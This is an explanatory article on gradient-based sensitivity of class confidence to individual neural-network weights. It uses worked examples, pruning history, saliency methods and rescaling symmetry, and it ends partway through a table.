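# Using gradients to find which weights drive a class prediction

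## Weights, class confidence and the idea of sensitivity

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Its behaviour depends on many learned numbers, called weights. The probability of a class varies smoothly with almost every small change to the weights, so researchers can differentiate it with respect to each weight and rank the weights by the result. They use these rankings to decide which weights a network can do without and to look for the weights behind a particular prediction. The derivative measures how the probability responds to a very small change in a weight, which can differ greatly from how much the prediction relies on that weight.

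### From input to class confidence

Stanford's course on computer vision has a typical small classifier in its lecture slides. Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, describe a network with 3,072 inputs, 100 units in the middle and 10 outputs. The inputs are enough for the three colour values of every pixel in a 32-by-32 image. Each middle unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and usually adds one more learned number, a bias. The unit then applies an activation function. The common default is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Ten output units form weighted sums of the 100 results in the same way, this time without the ReLU. That makes 308,200 weights and 110 biases. (Biases are parameters too, and one can differentiate with respect to them in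 just the same way.)

Without the ReLU, an extra layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide small groups of weights called filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map.

The ten final numbers are logits, raw scores that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For class c with logit s_c, the probability is

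p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Teaching notes from Calvin University compare this to turning players' skill scores into their chances of winning. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences count, so adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing. Class confidence is this probability for one class and one input. (It need not match how often the network is right.) Since softmax compares the classes with one another, a weight can raise the confidence in "cat" without touching the cat logit at all, simply by lowering the logit for "dog".

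### Partial derivatives and the backward pass

When one weight changes slightly and everything else stays fixed, the change in the output can be divided by the change in the weight. The partial derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the change in the weight shrinks to zero. When the output is class confidence, the partial derivative is the weight's sensitivity, ∂p_c/∂w. If the sensitivity is 0.3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the confidence by about 0.003.

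One could follow that recipe literally by nudging each weight and rerunning the network. Fei-Fei and colleagues call this numerical gradient slow and approximate, and recommend it only for checking code. The practical method is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input.

*An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a warm-up from the same course, illustrates the mechanism with the function f = (x + y) · z, where x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass computes q = x + y = 3 and then f = q · z = −12. The backward pass starts from f. Since f is q times z, its derivative with respect to z is q, or 3, and its derivative with respect to q is z, or −4. Since q changes one for one with x and with y, the derivative of f with respect to each of them is −4 × 1 = −4. Each step of the backward pass multiplies the derivative arriving from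 the output side by the step's local derivative and passes the product further back.

Inside a network, the local derivative for a weight is the number that the weight multiplies. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. So if a unit outputs zero for some image, every weight into it and every weight out of it has zero sensitivity for that image, though those weights may have nonzero sensitivity for other images.

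During training, backpropagation starts from the loss, a measure of the network's error on labelled examples. It can also start from the softmax probability of "cat", in which case a single backward pass shows how sensitive the network's confidence in "cat" is to each weight.

Gradients take relatively little computation. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the derivatives of a single output typically takes two to three times as much computation as the output itself, and always less than six times. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle and credits to an observation by Phil Wolfe. For neural networks specifically, the research group Epoch AI counts arithmetic operations and finds that the backward pass takes about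 twice as many as the forward pass for most layers. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the software must either keep them in memory or compute them again.

### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". Someone who wants to know why could be after several different things.

Someone asking what drives a class prediction might want to know which pixels mattered. This is input saliency, and it produces a picture with some regions highlighted. Or they might want to know which weights would change the confidence most if adjusted slightly, which is sensitivity. They might also want to know which weights the prediction depends on, meaning it would fail without them. Ablation tests this dependence directly by setting a weight to zero, running the network again and measuring what changes.

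Scores for inputs and scores for weights are easy to confuse. *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space* (Payne, Patrick and Fernandez) separates attributions (scores of responsibility for an output) into those for inputs, those for the intermediate features a network computes, and those for the parameters themselves. It criticizes some existing methods for scoring parts of a network because they pool the scores of the signals passing through those parts and ignore the effect of changing the parameters. The objection seems right, since a signal changes with every image while a weight stays fixed, and the output's derivative with respect to one differs from its derivative with respect to the other.

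The difference between sensitivity and dependence is subtler, since both concern weights. Take a toy classifier with two classes. The rival's logit is fixed at 0, and the logit for "cat" is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.01, x₁ = 10, w₂ = 5 and x₂ = 1.

The cat logit is then 0.1 + 5 = 5.1, and the confidence is 0.994. The derivative of the logit with respect to each weight is the input that the weight multiplies, so it is 10 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. Softmax scales both derivatives by the same factor, so the confidence is ten times as sensitive to w₁ as to w₂.

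Ablating w₁ barely changes the confidence, which is 0.993 at a logit of 5.0. Ablating w₂ reduces the logit to 0.1 and the confidence to 0.525, close to chance. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on w₂, the weight that the sensitivity ranking put last.

Part of the problem is that a derivative measures change per unit of weight, and w₂ is 500 times as far from zero as w₁. Multiplying each sensitivity by the weight's value corrects for this. The negative of this product, gradient times weight, is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero. For the logit, gradient times weight is 0.1 for w₁ and 5 for w₂. These are exactly the amounts by which the logit falls when each weight is ablated, because the logit is a linear function of each weight.

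The confidence is nonlinear, and at 0.994 the softmax curve is almost flat. Gradient times weight predicts that removing w₂ would lower the confidence by 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.47. The method still ranks w₂ first here, but it underestimates the drop by a factor of more than fifteen because the derivative describes the flat part of the curve, while removing w₂ moves the confidence down the steep part. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) raises the same objection to a family of pruning scores, which assume small changes even though removing a weight completely may be a large one.

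The main drawback of ablation is the amount of computation it needs. Scoring every weight of the Stanford example for one image takes 308,200 forward passes by ablation, but only one forward pass and one backward pass by sensitivity. Ablating weights one at a time would also miss weights that back each other up, where removing either one alone does no harm but removing both does. Testing every pair would take more than 47 billion passes.

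### Pruning scores, saliency maps and the prediction gradient

By the late 1980s, researchers were using derivatives to estimate the effect of removing parts of a network, so that they could prune it, or make it smaller. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly required a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they imagined a gate α on each unit's output, with α = 1 for normal operation and α = 0 for removal. They used backpropagation to compute the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1, then estimated the relevance by assuming that the error changes linearly between α = 1 and α = 0.

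Mozer and Smolensky tested the method on small problems. In one, a network had four inputs but needed only one of them. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36. The derivative-based estimate was far too low, at 0.46, but it still ranked that input first. In another, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of the 16 cases and a second unit handled the lone exception. The ranking of these two units depended on which error measure was differentiated. With an error measure that grows in proportion to the mistake, the estimated relevances averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, which is the sensible order. With squared error, the measure used in training, the order flipped, to 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Squared error flattens out as the output nears its target, so the cases that the network had learned best contributed almost nothing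 to the derivative.

Mozer and Smolensky also noted that the gate could sit on a single connection. The effective weight is then αw, and the derivative of the error E with respect to α at α = 1 is w · ∂E/∂w, which is again the gradient times the weight. Around the same time, Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored single weights with second derivatives in *Optimal Brain Damage*, because they judged it "prohibitively laborious" to delete each one in turn.

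These scores all concerned error over a training set. Derivatives for one class and one example came from work on inputs. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) took the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input features. They read its sign as the direction the prediction moves when a feature increases slightly, and its absolute value as the feature's influence. On a classic data set of iris flowers, petal size was the most important feature for telling *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, but it worked in opposite directions because *setosa* has smaller petals and *virginica* has larger ones. A single score for petal size, averaged over all the flowers, would hide this difference in direction.

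Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network with 1,000 image classes, ranking the pixels of a photograph with a single backward pass. They differentiated the logit rather than the softmax probability. When they generated images to maximise a class, they found that using the probability gave less striking pictures, which they explained by noting that it can be raised by suppressing the other classes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a form of ablation on the input, covering parts of an image and observing how the classifier's output changed.

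In 2015 the same kind of derivative moved inside the network. Lo, Cohen and Ding, in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to know which internal units matter for a given class. They observed that training already computes the answer on its way to the weights. By the chain rule, for a weight w feeding a unit with output o,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂o · ∂o/∂w,

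where L is the loss and y is the vector of class predictions. The middle factor, ∂y/∂o, is what they named the prediction gradient. Multiply the entry for one class by ∂o/∂w and the result is the sensitivity of that class's prediction to a single weight, so their unit scores are one step away from weight scores. (Later methods such as SNIP and parameter-space saliency do work with derivatives for the weights themselves.) Lo and colleagues averaged the prediction gradient over all images of a class. They then combined the units of each feature map into one number, the square root of the sum of squares, which discards the sign.

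They deliberately kept the test small, using a network with 23 feature maps that recognised 15 people from the Yale face database with an error rate of 4.88%. For five of the people, they ranked the feature maps and set their outputs to zero one after another. Removing the ten strongest maps made the network fail almost completely, while removing the ten weakest left its error over all 15 people below 25%.

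The ranking carries real information, but it is less clear what kind. Lo and colleagues did not report the effect of silencing ten maps at random, and they tested on the whole data set, including the training images. The same two maps, both in the last convolutional layer, ranked weakest for all five people, and some maps barely responded to any face. A method that only detected dead maps would therefore produce much of the contrast. Silencing the ten strongest maps for any one of the five people also ruined recognition of nearly everybody, although the overall decline was slower with the maps for two of them. One person's error rate rose sharply after the seven weakest maps were silenced, then fell when two more were. The effect of silencing a map thus depends on which others are already silenced, and separate scores for each map can't capture this.

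### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis and weight-removal tests can both help establish whether a gradient ranking of single weights is trustworthy. Mathematical analysis can prove that derivatives must miss some things, for example by showing that two networks with identical behaviour may have different rankings. It cannot settle how much this matters in networks that people train in practice. Tests that remove weights directly measure how much a prediction depends on them, and they are most informative when the experimenters also remove an equal number of random weights for comparison.

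Other methods learn which weights matter, typically by searching for a small set that preserves or destroys a behaviour. Comparing a gradient ranking with their results shows whether one backward pass finds the same weights as a much longer search, though both could be wrong. Finally, researchers can edit the highest-ranked weights and check whether the chosen class changes while the others stay the same. This is the best test of whether a ranking is useful for controlling a network. It is weaker evidence about why the network made its original prediction, because an edit can succeed even on weights the prediction never relied on.

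## How the derivative is computed and what its sign and size mean

Computing the derivative of a class's confidence with respect to a weight takes two steps. Backpropagation computes the derivative of each logit with respect to the weight, and the softmax formula combines these into the derivative of the confidence. Most misreadings start in the second step, because increasing a weight can raise a class's logit and still lower the confidence in that class.

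### The derivative of a logit

Take a weight w that carries the output h of one unit into another unit. The local derivative for w is h, the number that it multiplies. Let z_c be the logit of class c and let δ be the derivative of z_c with respect to the receiving unit's weighted sum. By the chain rule,

∂z_c/∂w = h · δ.

The derivative of the logit with respect to a weight is h · δ, where h is the activation entering the weight, computed in the forward pass, and δ is the derivative of the logit with respect to the summed input of the unit the weight feeds, computed in the backward pass. At the logit itself, δ is 1. For a hidden unit whose ReLU is on, δ is found by multiplying each outgoing weight by the δ of the unit it feeds and adding the results. If the ReLU is off, δ is zero. A bias works like a weight whose input is always 1, so its derivative is δ. A filter in a convolutional network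 applies the same weight at many positions of the image, so the derivative for that weight is the sum of h · δ over those positions.

The weight's own value is not one of the two factors, so in the toy classifier with weights of 0.01 and 5, the smaller weight could have the larger sensitivity.

A slightly bigger network illustrates the whole calculation. It has two inputs with values 1 and 2, two hidden ReLU units, two classes, A and B, and no biases. The first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 0.5, so its output is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The second has incoming weights −1 and 1, so its output is −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1. The weights from the hidden units to class A are 1 and 0.5, so its logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The weights to class B are 0.5 and 1, so its logit is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.622.

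The weight from input 2 into the second hidden unit multiplies an activation of 2. That hidden unit connects to class A's logit with a weight of 0.5, so the derivative of A's logit with respect to the input weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. It connects to class B's logit with a weight of 1, so the derivative of B's logit is 2 × 1 = 2.

### From logits to confidence

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

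log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k).

When w changes, the last term changes at the rate Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂w, because each exp(z_k) divided by the whole sum is p_k. The left side changes at the rate (1/p_c) ∂p_c/∂w. Multiplying through by p_c gives

∂p_c/∂w = p_c (∂z_c/∂w − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂w).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same formula for inputs and hidden activations, and the same derivation holds for weights. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, state the formula in words for the input features of a different kind of classifier that also ends in a softmax: a feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the scores.

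With two classes the formula shrinks to

∂p_A/∂w = p_A p_B (∂z_A/∂w − ∂z_B/∂w),

and in the example p_A p_B is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. The backward pass starts with a signal of 0.235 at A's logit and −0.235 at B's. The signal reaching the first hidden unit is 0.235 × 1 − 0.235 × 0.5 = 0.1175, and the signal reaching the second is 0.235 × 0.5 − 0.235 × 1 = −0.1175. Multiplying each signal by the activation entering the weight gives all eight sensitivities.

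| Weight | Value | Derivative of A's logit | Derivative of B's logit | Sensitivity of confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.470 |
| Hidden unit 2 to A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Hidden unit 1 to B | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.470 |
| Hidden unit 2 to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.235 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1175 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.235 |
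| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1175 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.235 |

### Sign and size

Increasing the weight in the last row raises A's logit, with a derivative of +1, but the weight's sensitivity is negative because B's logit rises twice as fast. If the weight changes from 1 to 1.1, the predicted change in confidence is 0.1 × −0.235 = −0.0235. Running the network again with the new weight gives a second hidden output of 1.2, logits of 2.6 and 2.2, and a confidence of 0.599, which is an actual change of −0.0238.

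A positive sensitivity means that a small increase in the weight raises the confidence. Whether the weight's current value supports the class depends on the sign of the weight as well as the sign of the sensitivity, because increasing a negative weight moves it towards zero. For example, the weight from input 1 to the second hidden unit has the value −1 and a sensitivity of −0.1175, and it supports A. Setting it to zero raises the second hidden output from 1 to 2, brings both logits to 3 and cuts the confidence in A from 0.622 to 0.5. Gradient times weight takes both signs into account.

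For weights into the logits, the sensitivity never changes sign between inputs, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Raising a weight from a ReLU unit to A's logit can only raise the confidence in A or leave it unchanged. For earlier weights, the sensitivity can change sign from one input to the next, either because the activation entering the weight changes sign or because a different set of later units is active.

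The size of a sensitivity is a rate, measured in probability per unit of weight. If two weights take the same very small step, the one with sensitivity 0.470 changes the confidence twice as much as the one with sensitivity 0.235. However, equal steps may not be comparable between weights. This is a serious problem because rescaling symmetry allows the units of individual weights to change without changing what the network computes.

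The derivatives also describe the network only at its current weights. In *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Through Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026) used derivatives with respect to the parameters to steer a small classifier that separates a disc from the ring around it. They tried to rotate the function it had learned or make it more symmetric. The function changed as the derivatives predicted when they recalculated the direction at every step. When they kept following the first direction instead, a trained network drifted away from the intended change, although an untrained one drifted much less.

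### Choosing the output to differentiate

The example has used A's confidence, but one could instead differentiate A's logit, its log-probability, its margin over a rival class, or the training loss. For a single labelled input, the training loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class.

| Output | Question its derivative answers | Weight given to one input when averaging (two classes) |
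|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | What raises A's raw score, whatever happens to the other classes? | Not comparable |
| Confidence in A | What raises A's probability, in absolute terms? | p(1 − p) |
| Log-probability of A | What raises A's probability, in proportion to its present level? | 1 − p |
| Margin of A over B | What favours A over this particular rival? | 1 |

Differentiating A's logit can rank the weights differently from differentiating the confidence in A, even on a single input. In the example, the logit's largest derivatives are 2 each, for the weight from the first hidden unit to A and the weight from input 2 into that hidden unit. Its derivatives with respect to the two weights into B's logit are zero. For the confidence in A, one of those two weights into B ties for the largest derivative in absolute value. Someone who wants to know why the network chose A over B would miss that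 weight if they differentiated only A's logit.

Confidence and log-probability, by contrast, rank the weights in the same order on a single input, since one derivative is the other divided by p. With only two classes, the margin gives that order too. The three orders can differ when the derivatives are averaged over inputs, as the last column of the table shows. The derivative of the confidence emphasizes inputs where the confidence is near 0.5, because it contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The derivative of the log-probability emphasizes inputs where the class has a low probability, because its factor is 1 − p, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01 at the same confidences. The derivative of the margin has no such factor, so it counts all inputs equally.

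A small comparison by Lerma and Lucas fits this pattern. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions behind a prediction. For one example image, switching from probability to log-probability made almost no visible difference, but it did make a difference for a variant that combines gradients from a series of inputs.

Researchers haven't agreed on which output is best to differentiate. Lerma and Lucas favour the probability in general, on the grounds that its gradient alone captures the whole effect on the loss, while capturing it with logits requires the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes the question as still debated. *Grad-CAM++*, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), uses the exponential of the logit because its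 higher derivatives are easy to compute. For one input, this only multiplies every first derivative of the logit by the same positive number. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), neither logits nor probabilities were consistently better for plain gradient methods, though logits were better for locating the relevant part of the image. All of this evidence concerns inputs or feature maps, so it's weak guidance for ranking weights. For weights, it's better to choose the output based on the question one wants answered.

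### Why loss gradients are small on well-fitted data

Software for training already computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, so it's tempting to use that as the ranking. For cross-entropy the derivative is

∂L/∂w = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∂z_k/∂w,

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every logit derivative comes with a factor p_k − y_k, the gap between the probability and its target. On an example that the network has fitted well, all of these gaps are close to zero, however strongly the weight moves the logits.

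If A is the correct class in the worked example, the gaps are −0.378 and 0.378, and the loss derivative for the weight from the first hidden unit to A is −0.755. If A's margin were 7 instead of 0.5, with the same activations, the gaps would be about −0.0009 and 0.0009 and the loss derivative about −0.0018, but the derivative of the margin would still be 2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that noise left over from the randomness of training can easily dominate loss gradients this small.

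The average derivative is also zero for every weight if training has brought the average loss to a minimum. This holds even if the network fits some examples badly, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, but the small gaps on well-fitted examples remain.

In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks via Sensitivity-Driven Regularization*, Tartaglione, Lepsøy and colleagues (2018) showed that the absolute loss derivative for a weight can't exceed the sum of its absolute logit derivatives, because no gap can exceed 1 in size. A large loss derivative therefore means that the outputs are sensitive to the weight, but a small one doesn't mean they are insensitive, since nearly all loss derivatives are small near a minimum of the loss. Their pruning method instead used the absolute derivatives of the network's outputs, either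 for the correct class alone or averaged over all classes.

Loss gradients are more useful for studying mistakes, because the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the true label are then large. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) uses parameter-space saliency, which ranks parameters by the absolute gradient of the loss on an input, to find the filters whose correction would reduce the loss most.

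### Adding one function to every logit

Logit gradients avoid the fading, but two classifiers that give identical probabilities on every input can have completely different logit gradients. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so Srinivas and Fleuret can add any differentiable function of the input, g(x), to every logit without changing the probabilities, the loss or the loss gradient. But this changes each logit's gradient with respect to the input by the gradient of g. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and advise against using them for interpretation.

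Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. They summed the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The classifier's probabilities stayed the same. Grad-CAM heatmaps based on logits moved to the top left corner of the picture, whether it showed a football or a dog, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not move.

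In the form that Srinivas and Fleuret give, the argument doesn't automatically carry over from inputs to weights. If g depends only on the input, its derivative with respect to the network's weights is zero, so the logit derivatives for those weights don't change. Lerma and Lucas instead added a function built from the network's own activations. It depends on every earlier weight that influences those activations, so adding it changes the logit derivatives for those weights.

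The worked example shows that the derivative of a logit can change sign without any change in the probabilities. Subtracting 1 from both weights leading out of the second hidden unit changes the weight to A from 0.5 to −0.5 and the weight to B from 1 to 0. For any input, this lowers both logits by the second hidden unit's output, so the probabilities stay the same. For the original input, the logits are now 1.5 and 1, and the confidence in A is still 0.622. The derivative of A's logit with respect to the weight from input 2 into the second hidden unit changes from +1 to −1, but all eight sensitivities of the confidence are unchanged.

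The change affects logit derivatives only for weights before the final layer, which make up most of a deep network. For a weight leading directly into A's logit, the derivative is the activation that the weight multiplies, which stays the same.

Shifts that add the same amount to every logit can also arise in ordinary training. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that training does not push a classifier to relate such shifts to the features of an image. For the weights from one hidden unit to all the classes, the loss derivatives are the unit's output times the gaps p_k − y_k, which always add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of those weights from its random starting value, and this average feeds into the logit derivatives of every earlier weight. With a thousand classes the random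 values mostly average out, but with two they may not. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the average towards zero.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) suggests taking each unit that feeds the logits and subtracting its mean weight across the classes from each of its weights. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, and a unit that feeds all the classes equally then contributes nothing to any of them. In the example, the second hidden unit's weights to A and B become −0.25 and 0.25. The derivative of A's logit with respect to the weight from input 2 into that unit becomes −0.5, which now has the same sign as the sensitivity of the confidence.

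Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that logit gradients are often informative in ordinary networks because they partly reflect what images of a class look like, not just how the network tells classes apart. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that strengthened or weakened the gradients' information about what the images look like. The strengthened version was less accurate than the weakened one (72.20% against 74.87%), but its gradients were better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without. How informative a network's logit gradients are can therefore have little to do with how accurately it classifies.

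Probability gradients are guaranteed to stay the same only if a change leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, very rapid oscillation to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient by any amount. Like their first argument, this one concerns gradients with respect to inputs.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

Differentiating a difference between logits avoids the problem, because anything the logits share cancels. Class-contrastive methods use this idea to explain why the network chose one class and not the others. Wang and Wang compare three versions in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes' derivatives from the chosen class's derivative. Max contrast subtracts only the derivative for the highest-scoring other class, which gives the derivative of the margin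 between the two. Weighted contrast, which they propose, subtracts an average of the other classes' derivatives weighted by each class's probability.

The three contrasts can give different results for the same weight. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and raising a weight changes these logits at rates of 1, 2 and −2. Mean contrast for the first class is 1 − 0 = 1, so the weight seems to favour the class. Max contrast is 1 − 2 = −1, so the weight seems to count against it. Weighted contrast multiplies the rivals' rates by 0.73 and 0.27, which gives 1 − (0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × (−2)) = 0.08. Raising the weight hardly affects the class's overall standing, because it helps one rival and hurts the other.

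Weighted contrast is closely tied to the confidence formula, which one can rearrange as

∂p_c/∂w = p_c (1 − p_c) (∂z_c/∂w − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∂z_k/∂w), where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c).

The second bracket is the weighted contrast, so differentiating the probability on one input already gives a contrastive ranking. Wang and Wang recommend computing it this way because it takes only one backward pass. Cai finds an equivalent result for heatmaps, where the map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit map and those of the other classes.

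The factor p_c (1 − p_c) shrinks the derivative of the probability towards zero when the network is very confident. In Cai's example, the classifier recognised an axolotl in a photograph with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal. Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This restores the signal, but the logit term makes the derivative depend on shared shifts again. The log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), avoid both problems. Their derivative is exactly the weighted contrast without the factor in front, so it neither shrinks with confidence nor changes when all the logits shift together.

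Wang and Wang tested the idea on images. In one of their examples, the classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for the correct species and 0.731 for northern fulmar. They then blurred the regions that Grad-CAM had marked as counting against albatross, which should have raised the albatross probability. It fell to 0.013 when they used the logit-based map and rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted contrast.

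Their larger tests support the same conclusion. On a data set of 200 bird species, they took images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two. The share averaged 0.290. Keeping only the regions marked as favouring the runner-up, and blurring the rest, raised it to 0.406 with logit-based Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. With the logit-based map, keeping only the regions marked as counting against the runner-up gave 0.418, slightly more than keeping those marked as favouring it, so the map had located the bird but had not separated the two species.

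In another test, Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the direction of the gradient, for nine networks. Changes in probability matched changes in accuracy, but changes in the logit matched neither. The algebra behind these results also applies to weights, but they did not rank weights.

Contrastive scores can also miss weights that support several classes at once. A weight that helps the network detect birds in general may raise the albatross and fulmar logits by the same amount. If those two classes hold nearly all of the probability, the weight's contrastive score is close to zero, even though the network might not recognise a bird at all without it. Wang and Wang likewise found that explanations of the logit located the object better than contrastive explanations did. A contrastive score near zero means that a small change in the weight would barely change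 the relative probabilities of the leading classes.

### From derivatives to a ranking

Once the output is settled, producing a ranking takes a few more decisions:

1. Choose the inputs. One photograph gives a ranking for one prediction, and a set of photographs gives a ranking for the class.
2. For each input, run the network forward, start a backward pass from the chosen output, and record the derivative for every weight.
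3. Combine the derivatives for each weight across the inputs, with or without their signs.
4. If the aim is to compare larger parts of the network, combine the scores of the weights in each filter or row.
5. Sort the scores, either across the whole network or separately within each layer, matrix or row.

A signed average shows whether increasing a weight would raise the output on average. An absolute average shows how strongly the output responds, regardless of direction. A second input to the worked example, with the values 2 and −1, illustrates the difference. The network also assigns this input to A, with a confidence of 0.679, but the second hidden unit is off. The two weights into the first hidden unit have sensitivities of 0.218 and −0.109, compared with 0.1175 and 0.235 on the first input.

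| Weight into hidden unit 1 | First input | Second input | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 0.1175 | 0.218 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| From input 2 | 0.235 | −0.109 | 0.063 | 0.172 |

The weight from input 1 ranks well ahead by the signed average, but the weight from input 2 ranks narrowly first by the absolute average. Someone who plans to edit a weight to make the network favour A in general needs the signed average, while someone looking for weights that are risky to disturb needs the absolute one.

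Both kinds are in current use. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) uses a signed average to study the inputs of a network that sorts curves from number theory into two classes. For each class, it averages the derivative of that class's logit over the held-out curves that the network assigns to the class. During training, the two profiles became smooth and roughly opposite to each other, a pattern that absolute values would have erased. Muriithi and colleagues square each parameter's derivatives, average them over inputs and outputs, and take the square root. Like an absolute average, this discards the sign, but it gives more influence to inputs with large derivatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep only the positive gradients of feature maps, to find features that raise the class score. Applied to weights, that rule would discard every negative weight whose presence supports the class,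 such as the −1 in the worked example.

Training software normally adds up the gradients for a batch of inputs before returning them. Taking absolute values after that gives the size of the signed average, because positive and negative gradients have already cancelled each other. Averaging the absolute values requires a separate derivative for each input.

Signed sensitivities can also cancel when weights are grouped by filter. Their sum gives the effect of increasing all the filter's weights by the same small amount, which is seldom a change anyone would want to make. Averaging absolute values is more common, and it also keeps filters with many weights from scoring higher just because of their size. *Where do Models go Wrong?* groups absolute loss gradients by filter, then standardises each filter's score using statistics from the ImageNet validation set. This makes layers easier to compare,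 because raw gradients differ a lot in scale from layer to layer. It also means that the highest-scoring filters are those the loss is unusually sensitive to on this input, which may not be the ones it is most sensitive to.

The final sort depends on which weights are ranked together. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes two options for pruning language models, using scores based on loss gradients from 128 passages of text. In a weight matrix, each row holds the weights into one output unit. One option ranks all the weights in a matrix together and removes the lowest-scoring share, so a row full of low scores can lose most of its weights. The other removes the same share from every row, so no output unit loses a larger share than another, but it may delete weights that score higher than some it keeps in other rows.

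## Why rankings depend on the scale of the weights

A sensitivity ranking compares how much the output changes when each weight changes by the same small amount. In a ReLU network this comparison is partly arbitrary, because many sets of weights compute the same function, and each set has its own sensitivities.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by a positive factor λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses this operation to define rescaling symmetry. Each hidden unit can have a different λ, so the Stanford network with 100 hidden units has 100 free choices of λ.

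In the worked example with two inputs and two hidden units, dividing the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 reduces the unit's output from 2 to 0.2. The logits stay at 2.5 and 2, and the confidence in class A stays at 0.622, but the sensitivities of all four weights attached to that unit change.

| Weight | Value, before and after | Sensitivity, before and after | Gradient times weight, before and after |
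|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 to A | 1, 10 | 0.470, 0.047 | 0.470 |
| Hidden unit 1 to B | 0.5, 5 | −0.470, −0.047 | −0.235 |
| Hidden unit 2 to A | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.1175 |
| Hidden unit 2 to B | 1 | −0.235 | −0.235 |
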